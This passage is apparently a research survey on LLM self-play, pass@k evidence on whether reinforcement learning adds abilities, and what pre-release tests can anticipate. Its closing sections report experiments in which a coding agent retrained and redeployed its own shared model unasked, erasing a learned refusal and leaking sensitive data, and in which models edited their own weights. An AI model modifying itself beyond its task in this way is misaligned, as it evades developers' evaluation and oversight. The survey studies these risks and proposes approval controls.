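| DiagEvo | A second model that diagnoses mistakes | 53.5 | 57.4 | 41.9 |

Systems with outside help usually scored higher, but not always by much. SPICE beat R-Zero by more than two points on the smaller Qwen model but by only 0.1 on the larger. Absolute Zero did no better than R-Zero on the two Qwen models despite its perfect labels, perhaps because it trains on code and this comparison contains no coding benchmarks. Wei and colleagues took most of the other systems' scores from the DARC paper, so small differences may not mean much.

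DiagEvo needs no documents or example questions. After each round, a separate model compares a solution that disagreed with the majority-vote label with one that agreed, and notes where the reasoning first differs. In one case, the solver had to solve log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. The algebra gives 3 + 2√3 and 3 − 2√3, but the second is impossible because x must be greater than 5. The diagnosing model recorded the mistake as a failure to check which solutions are allowed. In later rounds, the challenger wrote new questions that tested for the same failure in other settings, until the solver's answers to them agreed often enough.

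Wei and colleagues also drop any question where the second most common answer has nearly as many votes as the first. On the eight-billion-parameter model, DiagEvo's mathematics average rose for five rounds to 72.3%, then fell to 71.4% by the seventh. Without the diagnoses, it peaked at 69.5% in the third round. On a shared set of questions from the fifth round, the full system also labelled more questions correctly, 75% compared with 65% for ordinary self-play.

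The system uses no documents, but it still depends on outside resources. The second model was already trained, and Wei and colleagues used 600 labelled questions to choose settings and to decide which round's model to keep. R-Diverse similarly relies on an outside coding model.

DiagEvo's results were fairly repeatable, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points on any one benchmark over three runs. This kind of self-play also does not depend on documents or users that appear only after release, so a developer could run the same recipe before release and expect similar average scores. However, the choice of recipe changes the final score for Qwen3-4B by more than six points in this table.

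### Self-play without right answers

Voting works poorly for tasks such as giving advice or writing an essay, where two good answers rarely match. Another model could judge the answers, but if the judge stays fixed, the solver may learn to exploit its biases. The solver also cannot learn distinctions beyond those the fixed judge can make.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, avoid both voting and a judge. The proposer writes a question together with a hint. The model answers without the hint, and the system then measures how much less likely that same answer becomes once the model sees the hint. For an answer of T tokens, a₁ to a_T, the proposer's reward before penalties is

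δ = (1/T) Σₜ [log P(aₜ | question) − log P(aₜ | question and hint)],

where each probability also takes the earlier tokens of the answer into account. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.6 without the hint and 0.3 with it, δ would be log 2, or about 0.69. Training then makes the model prefer the answer it writes with the hint, so that eventually it can do as well without one. The best gains that they highlight are 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended instructions, and 5.21 on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems.

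δ measures how much a hint changes an answer, not whether the answer improves, so a confident but misleading hint could score very well. The system trains only on the half of the pairs with the smaller shifts, which may remove some of the worst cases. The paper's mathematical guarantee assumes that answers written with hints are usually better.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge but trains it along with the challenger and solver. This requires pairs of answers whose ranking can be predicted without asking the judge. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer ranks above the challenger's, since only the solver has practised answering. In the other, an answer the models assemble from smaller subtasks ranks above one the solver writes in a single attempt. These rankings won't always be right, but they are right often enough to be useful.

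J-Zero beat its baselines by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them. It improved for at least ten rounds, the longest run of gains among these systems, while R-Zero and G-Zero got worse after two. This suggests that R-Zero's early decline came from its design rather than from a general limit on self-play. However, J-Zero's judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a model that another developer had already trained to score answers, so the "zero data" in the paper's title applies only to the self-play loop.

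### Can a closed loop keep producing something to learn?

A more basic objection to self-play is that if the tasks, answers and scores all come from one set of weights, it is hard to see where anything new could come from. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) take this objection seriously in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, but do not think it is fatal. They argue that progress depends on how much of the new data a particular model can learn from, and that this amount has to grow from round to round.

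Their definition uses the idea of compressing data X with a predictive model P. Among the models that fit within a fixed size and computing budget, it selects the one that minimises

|P| + E[log(1/P(X))].

The first term is the length of the description of the model, and the second is the surprise that remains when the model predicts the data. For the best P, the first term is the learnable information and the second is what still looks random. A million zeros contain almost none of either, while a million coin tosses contain plenty of surprise but nothing to learn. Good training data lies somewhere between the two. Where it lies depends on the learner, because a proof that teaches one model something useful may look like noise to a weaker one.

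A closed loop can teach a model something because some calculations are much easier in one direction than in the other. A proposer can easily multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, while a solver that sees only 3,233 has to search for the two factors. Absolute Zero's abduction tasks work this way. The loop adds no facts, but the solver can learn a lasting skill from searching.

Liu and colleagues draw three recommendations from this. The proposer and the scoring should improve as the solver does, the model's size or thinking time should grow, and the system should look for outside information when its own runs low. The evidence fits the first recommendation best. Systems that updated their judge or stored old questions kept improving for longer than R-Zero. So did larger models, which is consistent with the second recommendation. Outside information clearly helped in some cases, but R-Diverse improved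 for five rounds without new documents and J-Zero for ten. Ten rounds are too few to establish whether a loop can continue indefinitely.

### Learning to predict natural data from programs alone

The most extreme experiment so far is *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), in which both models start from random weights and never train on anything people wrote. The other systems all start from models already trained on a large part of the internet.

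One model, the generator, writes programs in a tiny language that can in principle express any computation. Every string of its instructions is a valid program, so none fails because of a syntax error. The programs output sequences of bytes, and the other model, the learner, trains to predict each next byte. Text, pictures and sound are all stored as bytes, so the researchers can test the learner on real files of any kind.

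The generator needs a reward that favours useful sequences. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding difficulty, but random bytes are maximally hard to predict and the learner gains nothing from them. They instead reward a program if learning from it would continue what the learner has recently been learning. To measure this, they compare the gradient from the program's output with the change in the learner's weights since the halfway point of its training so far. Suppose the learner has two weights, which have changed by (3, 0) over that period. Leaving out some scaling, a sequence with gradient (−2, 0.1) gets a reward of 6, because the gradient lies almost along the same line as the weight change and the sign is ignored. A noise sequence with gradient (0.1, 2) gets 0.3, and a sequence the learner has already mastered gets about zero because its gradient is close to zero.

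The generator produced programs that print geometric sequences, such as 1, 3, 9, 27, by round 256, and programs that print Fibonacci numbers by round 512. Neither kind appeared among 164 million programs drawn at random from the same language.

The learner's predictions of real text, code, images, speech and music improved steadily as the researchers used more computing. The loss closely followed a power law,

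L(C) = E + A·C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computing, E is a floor that the loss approaches, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each kind of data. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much computing would remove about a fifth of the loss above the floor. The measured exponents were similar to those for models trained directly on the same kind of natural data, with DNA as an exception. Training on random programs from the same language improved the loss much more slowly, so the generator's choices clearly mattered. New learners also did better on data from later versions of the generator, and this data contained more learnable information by the measure that Liu and colleagues use. In this small setting, then, a closed loop did go on producing something new to learn.

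The learner also picked up some abilities that nobody had trained directly. Given enough examples in its prompt, it could reverse strings almost perfectly, and it learned to add numbers by working out the rule from the examples.

These models were far from being useful language models. They had fewer than 25 million weights, about 0.01% as many as GPT-3, and could read only 4,096 bytes at a time. The researchers used no natural data for training, but they chose settings based on the loss on web text and DNA. On text and code, a simpler method that trains on sequences from artificial grammars did better. A smooth curve for average loss is also little help in predicting which abilities will appear or when, which is a problem for any extrapolation from small runs.

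Cowsik and colleagues distinguish general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, from facts that happen to be true of one world. Self-play on programs can teach the patterns but not the facts, even with more computing. A model trained only this way could become very good at continuing sequences without learning which chemicals are poisonous. A released language model has already learned many such facts, so better general reasoning could make them more useful. Cowsik and colleagues think their loop might also work from a trained model, but all their experiments started from random weights.

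## Whether self-training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

How much a pre-release test can anticipate depends on whether later training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about which better describes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind many of the systems described so far. Most test this by giving the base model (the model before this training) hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem and looking for problems that only the trained model can solve.

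### What pass@k measures

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@256 on that problem is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. A benchmark's pass@256 is the average over its problems.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from samples. The usual method, which Mark Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, is to generate n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

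1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. If one of four answers is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of 1/4 into the first formula would give 0.44, and that shortcut comes out too low on average.

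If a model fails all n attempts at a problem, its chance p of success on each attempt could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. So 256 failures in a row rule out success rates above roughly 1.2%, but not a rate of one in a thousand.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. They tested mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the largest base model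 was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

In a more controlled experiment, they trained the seven-billion-weight Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
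| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on new problems with a single attempt (pass@1), but with 256 attempts (pass@256) the model solved fewer of them than before. The base model's pass@256 would have been a safe upper limit on the trained model's pass@1, but it was about 40 points too high to be a useful forecast. The same was true of all six reinforcement learning algorithms the team tried.

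The individual problems show a similar pattern. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a group of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved 19 of these.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes good answers more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning. They also report that the base model gives high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked only two problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, finding that training changed which outputs a model produced but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors.

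Distillation gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every k. Self-training that uses demonstrations from a stronger model could therefore give a model abilities that the base model's samples don't suggest.

### ProRL, and a retest with thousands of attempts

The best-known counterexample is ProRL (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025). It trains a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual and takes several measures to stop it from settling on a few answers too early. One is a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which the system resets from time to time. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL expanded what the model could solve on certain puzzles where the base model did poorly.

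Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, retested ProRL with far more attempts, up to 16,384 per question on some puzzles. Four of ProRL's authors were on the team. Of 3,404 questions, both the base model and the newer ProRL model solved 2,388 at least once, and neither solved 793. The base model alone solved 175, and ProRL alone solved 48.

Much of what had looked like new ability was better reliability. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of questions at the first attempt and the base model solved 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every question. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. The base model had also lost marks because it often wrote its answers in a form that the checker rejected. ProRL had trained on these kinds of puzzles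 and generally used the right form. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker more flexible before comparing the two.

Even so, ProRL stayed ahead on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts shown. The 48 new questions are 2% of those it solved, so sampling the base model thousands of times would have anticipated the other 98%. Some of the 48 may also be due to chance, because a second run of the same base model would probably solve a few questions that the first run missed. All eight trained models in the study lost more questions than they gained.

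A net loss can still include gains on some problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems during training and found that some became solvable for the first time while others stopped being solvable. When the researchers used only problems on which all eight training attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

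*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. If a model finds the right approach to a problem in only 2% of attempts, a batch of eight attempts will miss it about 85% of the time. The model can then settle on a wrong approach before training has rewarded the right one. A falling pass@256 is therefore good evidence that training has made some solutions harder to find, but weak evidence that the model has learned nothing new.

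### Puzzles that the base model never solved

Sun and colleagues provide much stronger evidence for new abilities. They designed puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which robots carry strips of coloured tape. The model must write a program that reads colours from the front of the tape, adds colours to the end, and accepts or rejects each robot. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only robots whose tape contains a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The team invented both the puzzles and the programming language, so the model could not have memorised solutions.

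Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion weights, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.03%. After training on 742 other puzzles from the same family, it solved essentially all of the test puzzles.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed because no attempt ever earned a reward, so the team first scored each program by the share of test cases it passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. The team then resumed training from a checkpoint at this stage, again rewarding only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

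This result is worrying for anyone who relies on pre-release tests. Sampling would have given a score of zero, and a trial training run of a few hundred steps would have shown little improvement. Worked examples in the prompt might have produced an occasional success, but nothing in the base model's samples indicated near-perfect performance.

The recipe failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the success rate stayed at zero throughout. When the team replaced partial credit with practice on easier puzzles, puzzles about matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the harder family, but equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

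In another experiment, the same model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on features such as moving containers and gravity separately, it handled unfamiliar combinations of them 60% to 70% of the time, up from almost never. It still failed nearly every problem that required a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same weakness in mathematics, where reinforcement learning improved individual skills but left accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

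### How small improvements can look like a new ability

Some sudden gains have an explanation that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the multiplicative barrier. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole task about once in 27,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is below 1%. If training on shorter tasks raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will complete the 20-step task 36% of the time. For practical purposes the model has gained a new ability, although it could already do every step of the task.

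A tester could anticipate this kind of gain by measuring the steps separately. But a model must also be able to combine the steps, and evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning can teach this from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two-part problems then learned to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, it did not improve at all, even though it had the individual skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with an earlier study in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills.

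*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested a model on chains of four operations on a string of letters, such as rotating it or changing its case. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. When the model was first given supervised training on combining the operations, accuracy reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. With a simpler set of operations, accuracy was about 48% after supervised training and about 61% after reinforcement learning.

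Once a model can combine a few steps, it may be able to solve problems well beyond those it trained on. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5, 2 and 4 can make 48 as (3 + 5) × (2 + 4). After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced expressions like this one before long chains in which each calculation depends on the last. Success on balanced expressions might therefore give a tester an early sign of what a model will learn next, but pass@k alone would not show this order.

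Training can also go wrong because of the base model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor method if the base model rarely chooses the right step and wrong steps sometimes lead to the right answer. Two base models that both score close to zero could therefore respond very differently to the same training.

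### Sharpening: getting better without new information

Gains from self-training without outside feedback are harder to explain, because a model cannot create information it does not have. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain them as "sharpening". A model may be able to recognise a good answer without being likely to write it. Sharpening trains the model to give the answers it rates most highly more often. In the simplest version, the rating is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer.

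Suppose a model begins an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses evenly among three endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. After B, it chooses one ending 90% of the time, which gives that answer a probability of 36%. If the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, it will start with A and miss its most likely answer. Sharpening would train it to give the 36% answer every time. If that answer is correct, accuracy rises from 36% to 100% without any new information. If it is wrong, the model loses any chance it had of being right. The same can happen in TTRL when the majority-vote label is wrong.

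One way to train a model on its own judgment is to sample several answers to each question, keep the one the model rates highest, and fine-tune the model on it. Huang and colleagues prove that this works when the base model gives enough probability to its best answers, a condition they call coverage. They also show that reinforcement learning can avoid the need for coverage if it deliberately explores unusual answers. So even in this theory, where all the knowledge comes from the base model, a limited number of samples may not reveal what training will bring out. The theory also doesn't limit what systems like Absolute Zero can learn, because a Python interpreter gives them information about which answers are right.

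How much a model can gain this way depends on whether it is better at judging answers than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers.

For example, a model might write 100 answers, of which 40 are right. If it then keeps the 50 that it judges best and 30 of those are right, its accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, and the gap is 20 points. (The full definition also allows the model to give answers different weights instead of keeping or discarding them.)

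The gap varied a lot between tasks. On trivia questions, it was below one point for Qwen2 models of every size, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly. This makes sense, because a model that does not know a fact cannot check it either. The largest Qwen2 model solved only 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles, but keeping only the solutions it approved of raised its accuracy by 17 points, nearly tripling it. The smaller models had almost no gap on these puzzles, even though checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one.

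On school-level word problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of training, whatever the size of the model. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, the same pattern that Yue and colleagues later found in training that used true answers.

A developer can measure the gap before release, without training anything, to estimate how much one round of such self-training could add. The actual gain can be larger than the gap, as it was for two of the models that Song and colleagues trained, because those models also learned to put their answers in the required format. Song and colleagues also found that the gap, measured relative to the room left for improvement, grew with the computing used to train the base model, so estimates from small models could be too low for larger ones.

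### Why random rewards raised some scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on the true answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore required no information about which answers were correct.

They trace this to a detail of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO limits how much one update can raise the probability of a piece of text, relative to its earlier value. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.1 can rise only to about 0.12. For a probability of 0.9, the maximum would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limit has no effect. Random rewards encourage and discourage everything equally often, but the limit restrains only the rarer choices, so on average the model does more of what it already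 tended to do.

One such habit of this model was writing its reasoning as computer code, without running it. Random and other uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, accuracy on MATH-500 rose along with the use of code. A test before release that asked the model to reason in code would probably have revealed part of the gain.

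Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results to contaminated data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the random rewards activate memorised shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation for its own experiments. It found no overlap between its training data and the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, and reports that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. The cause remains unsettled, but none of these explanations involves the model learning new mathematics from the rewards.

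The same trick often failed on Llama and OLMo models, so published gains on Qwen models need careful reading. TTRL's large improvement on MATH-500 came from this same model, and Absolute Zero helped its Qwen models much more than its Llama model. These results could still be valid, since Qwen models may be better starting points. Comparing each method with random rewards on more than one family of models would show how much of the gain came from the method. The Manufactoria result is more convincing in this respect, because the model had no earlier successes that training could make more frequent and no published solutions to remember.

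### Lucky guesses and rare successes

A success at large k may be a lucky guess. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. If the base model catches up in this way, its pass@k is weak evidence of its ability.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for five of six AIME 2024 problems, excluding one unclear case. Programming problems are also hard to pass by guessing, and the base models caught up there too. Guessing alone therefore cannot explain the result.

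Correct answers reached through faulty reasoning may partly explain why base models catch up with their trained versions under pass@k. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was also correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, checked each solution several times, and confirmed some of the hardest cases by hand. With ordinary pass@k, a Qwen base model with 32 billion weights caught up with its trained version. With the stricter measure, the trained version stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva. The judge was a fairly small model, so some of its verdicts were probably wrong. The AIME 2025 result is still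 useful evidence because the problems came out after the base model's training data ended.

In a safety test, lucky guesses mostly cause false alarms, because they make the base model look more capable than it is. The danger from rare but real successes depends on whether someone can test many attempts without being detected. Suppose one attempt in 5,000 produces a working method of breaking into a computer network. Someone with a copy of the network could already find a working method by testing thousands of attempts automatically. Someone who had to try each attempt on the real network would probably be detected long before one worked. Training that raised the success rate to 50% would help the second person a great deal and the first only a little, even if it only made an existing ability more reliable.

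The tester faces the same difficulty. A tester who makes 256 attempts has about a 95% chance of missing a success that occurs once in 5,000 attempts. Agent tasks can take hours, so running many thousands of attempts at each would be very expensive. Where no program can check the result, as with a plan for a laboratory procedure, the tester would also need an expert to find the one good answer among thousands of bad ones.

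## AI agents that retrain or edit their own models

In nearly all the training described so far, researchers picked the method, started the run and decided whether to keep the result. Coding agents can now do each of these jobs, so a released model's weights could change without anyone deciding that they should. How likely this is depends on whether agents choose to train models and how good they are at it.

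### A coding agent that replaced its own model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes an experiment with an open-weights model, which an organisation can run and modify on its own computers. One copy of the model powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain-English requests into database queries. Both copies loaded the same stored weights.

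The queries were in kelp, a language the researchers had made up. A request to add "rating minus 1.09" as a new column, for example, had to become `kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`. The application scored 0% on a separate set of test queries.

The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle such queries correctly. They did not mention training or replacing the model. The agent could edit the application's code, but it also had access to the weights, training software and the means to deploy a new model. It identified the shared model as the source of the errors, fine-tuned it and replaced the original with the new version. The application and every later instance of the agent then ran on the new weights.

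Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and the model's weights, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the problem in the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it.

A tester might have anticipated the new skill by putting a description of kelp in the original model's prompt. The decision to retrain is harder to anticipate because it depended on which tools the agent had, and the developer of an open-weights model doesn't build the systems other people run it in. In a test without training software, the agent would only have edited code. The problem is narrower for models that customers reach through a company's online service, because a customer's agent has no weights to change.

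### Lost refusals and leaked information

Developers train models to refuse some requests, but later training can undo this. In one of Irregular's demonstrations, an agent's update removed a refusal that the model had learned. In another, the updated model learned sensitive information and could reproduce it without access to the original source. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that ran on the shared model.

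The loss of refusals fits the evidence on forgetting. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry made a model much worse at following precise instructions. Refusing is also a learned behaviour, and practice on database queries does nothing to maintain it. The agent could easily miss the loss, because it will test the kelp queries it has to fix, and those can improve whether or not the model still refuses dangerous requests.

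An update that removes a model's refusals can be as serious as one that teaches it a new skill. Suppose a developer finds before release that a model could help with something dangerous but reliably refuses, and releases it for that reason. If an update then removes those refusals, users can get the dangerous help even though the training taught the model nothing about the subject. Even a perfect forecast of the model's new skills would not have warned the developer.

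The demonstrations show that agents' updates can cause such losses, but not how often routine updates cause them. The evidence from self-generated curricula is even weaker, and is mainly the strange passages that a Llama model wrote during Absolute Zero's training.

Irregular recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model at all and on how the new model is evaluated and approved. Training and deployment can each be a normal part of an engineer's job, so an agent may have permission to do both even though nobody agreed to the combination.

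### Editing weights without training

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Jiajun Fan and colleagues told models to improve themselves and gave them the means to do it. The software blocked gradients, and the model had to write every change to its weights in code. SEAL, by contrast, wrote its own training material but relied on gradient steps to change its weights.

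The team used four Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. In each session, a model received its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, along with a Python workspace where it could read and overwrite its own weights. It could request up to 20 runs of itself. In a typical run, the edited and unedited versions answered the same problems, so the model could check whether its edit had helped.

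The largest model noticed that nearly all its finished answers were right, but that many answers ran out of tokens, which counted as wrong. In one session, it compared its internal state (the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next) on answers that finished and answers that did not. The difference gave it a direction, u, scaled to length one. It then changed two tables of weights in layer 8 by replacing each table W with

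W − αuuᵀW.

This shrinks the part of the table's output that lies along u by a fraction α and leaves the rest unchanged. If u is (1, 0) and α is 0.05, an output of (3, 4) becomes (2.85, 4). With this small edit, the model's accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The researchers had supplied a helper function for the formula, but the model chose the layer, the direction and the strength.

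They then added a check that tested each edit once, before the model submitted it, on 256 practice problems that the model could not otherwise use. The model then decided whether to go ahead. In the first eight sessions with this check, the model withdrew five times. In three it had found no edit worth keeping, and in two it gave up an edit after the check showed almost no benefit. The three edits it submitted, in sessions 1, 2 and 8, brought accuracy to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The first gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

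The model's best and simplest edit raised one setting by 0.5 in all 48 of its linear-attention layers, which store information from earlier text in a fixed-size memory. According to the model's explanation, this makes the layers forget faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

Accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, as Fan and colleagues emphasise, but the gains did not build on one another. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The three edits happened to come in order from worst to best, which three unrelated results would do one time in six. In the opposite order, the same rule would have replaced the best edit with a worse one, and then with the worst. Fan and colleagues suggest letting an edited model run the next session on itself, which would be a real test of repeated self-improvement.

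### A gain from finishing more answers

The 6.6-point gain looks different once unfinished answers are counted separately. The last column here divides the correct answers by the finished ones.

| Version of the 27-billion-weight model | Correct | Ran out of tokens | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86.1% |
| Session 2's edit | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86.1% |
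| Session 8's edit | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86.3% |

Almost all of the gain came from the edited models finishing their answers more often. When they did finish, they were hardly more accurate than the original models. In one example, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the 16,384-token limit, while the edited model stopped and answered correctly.

Finishing more answers is useful, but a tester could probably have anticipated much of this gain without changing the weights. Only about a sixth of the original model's unfinished answers were stuck in a loop, so a higher length limit might have let many of the others finish. Existing methods can also stop a model's reasoning at a set point and make it answer. Fan and colleagues compared the edited and original models only at the same limit and without these methods. Unlike a higher limit, their edits do reduce the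 computing needed for every later answer.

The check before submission predicted the size of the gain poorly. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points in the check, but 0.5 and 6.6 points on new problems. Session 2's edit gained 6.6 points in the check and 4.0 on new problems. Chance explains some of this mismatch. The check also limited answers to 4,096 tokens, a quarter of the limit in the final test, and the edits were addressing the problem of running out of tokens. The check was useful for stopping two apparently useless edits, but an automatic system that used it to choose the best edit would have chosen the wrong one.

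### A damaged copy, and models that broke themselves

The same team also gave each model a damaged copy of itself to repair. They had overwritten eight rows of one weight table with strong noise, but told the model only that some values were corrupt. The damaged copy of the largest model solved none of 200 new mathematics problems. The largest model searched its copy for unusual weights and found one that was 1,397 times the typical size for its table. No other table it checked had a weight more than 163 times its typical size. The model then capped the extreme values in that table and 19 others.

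The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the table that the team had damaged would have given 55.0%, so the model's extra changes lowered the score. The repair also raised the copy's average score on six picture-based benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had tested the repair only on text.

The repair changed about 158,000 of the copy's 27 billion weights, so a very small edit can sometimes raise a score from zero to a respectable level. However, the model was capable before it was artificially damaged, and the team knew that a fix existed. A model that scores zero because it never learned a skill may need a much larger edit to gain it.

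None of the smaller models improved or repaired itself. The smallest wrote that it had no weights to edit, and nine in ten of the code blocks it wrote while editing itself failed. The model with four billion weights kept adding edits even though its edited version scored zero in 17 tests, then withdrew them all at the end. The model with nine billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

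Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but the evidence is weaker for self-improvement than for repair. All four model sizes were given the same repair task, but their self-improvement sessions differed. Each smaller model had one complete session on its own weights, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. The largest model also failed under those conditions and withdrew its edit. It succeeded only in later sessions with shorter answers, which let it run many more tests, and the smaller models had no such sessions.

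An automatic system that installed whatever its model submitted would have put the broken nine-billion-weight model into service. The method runs the model only in the ordinary way, with no training software, so an operator who watched only for training jobs would miss the change. Comparing the stored weights with the tested version would reveal it. The researchers recommend testing each new version for safety as well as for the task, then having people confirm it before anyone uses it.

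### How well agents train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can post-train a model when asked to. Post-training turns a base model, which is a raw text predictor, into a useful assistant. Each agent gets a small base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. It must find the data, write the training code and submit a trained model. The full test pairs four base models with seven benchmarks.

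In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The base model solved none of the first 20 it tried. The agent found a public collection of programming examples and wrote a filter to remove any that overlapped with the test. Its first training run, on 203,178 examples, timed out after almost six hours. It cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file, and used the time left for a final run on 30,000. The trained model solved 37.3% of the problems. The agent's usage cost $4.62, and the chip cost roughly $30.

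In the March 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average of 23.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored 9.9%. The average gives more weight to benchmarks where the official post-training had added less.

| Benchmark | Base models, no examples | Base models, examples in the prompt | After training by Opus 4.6 | Official post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
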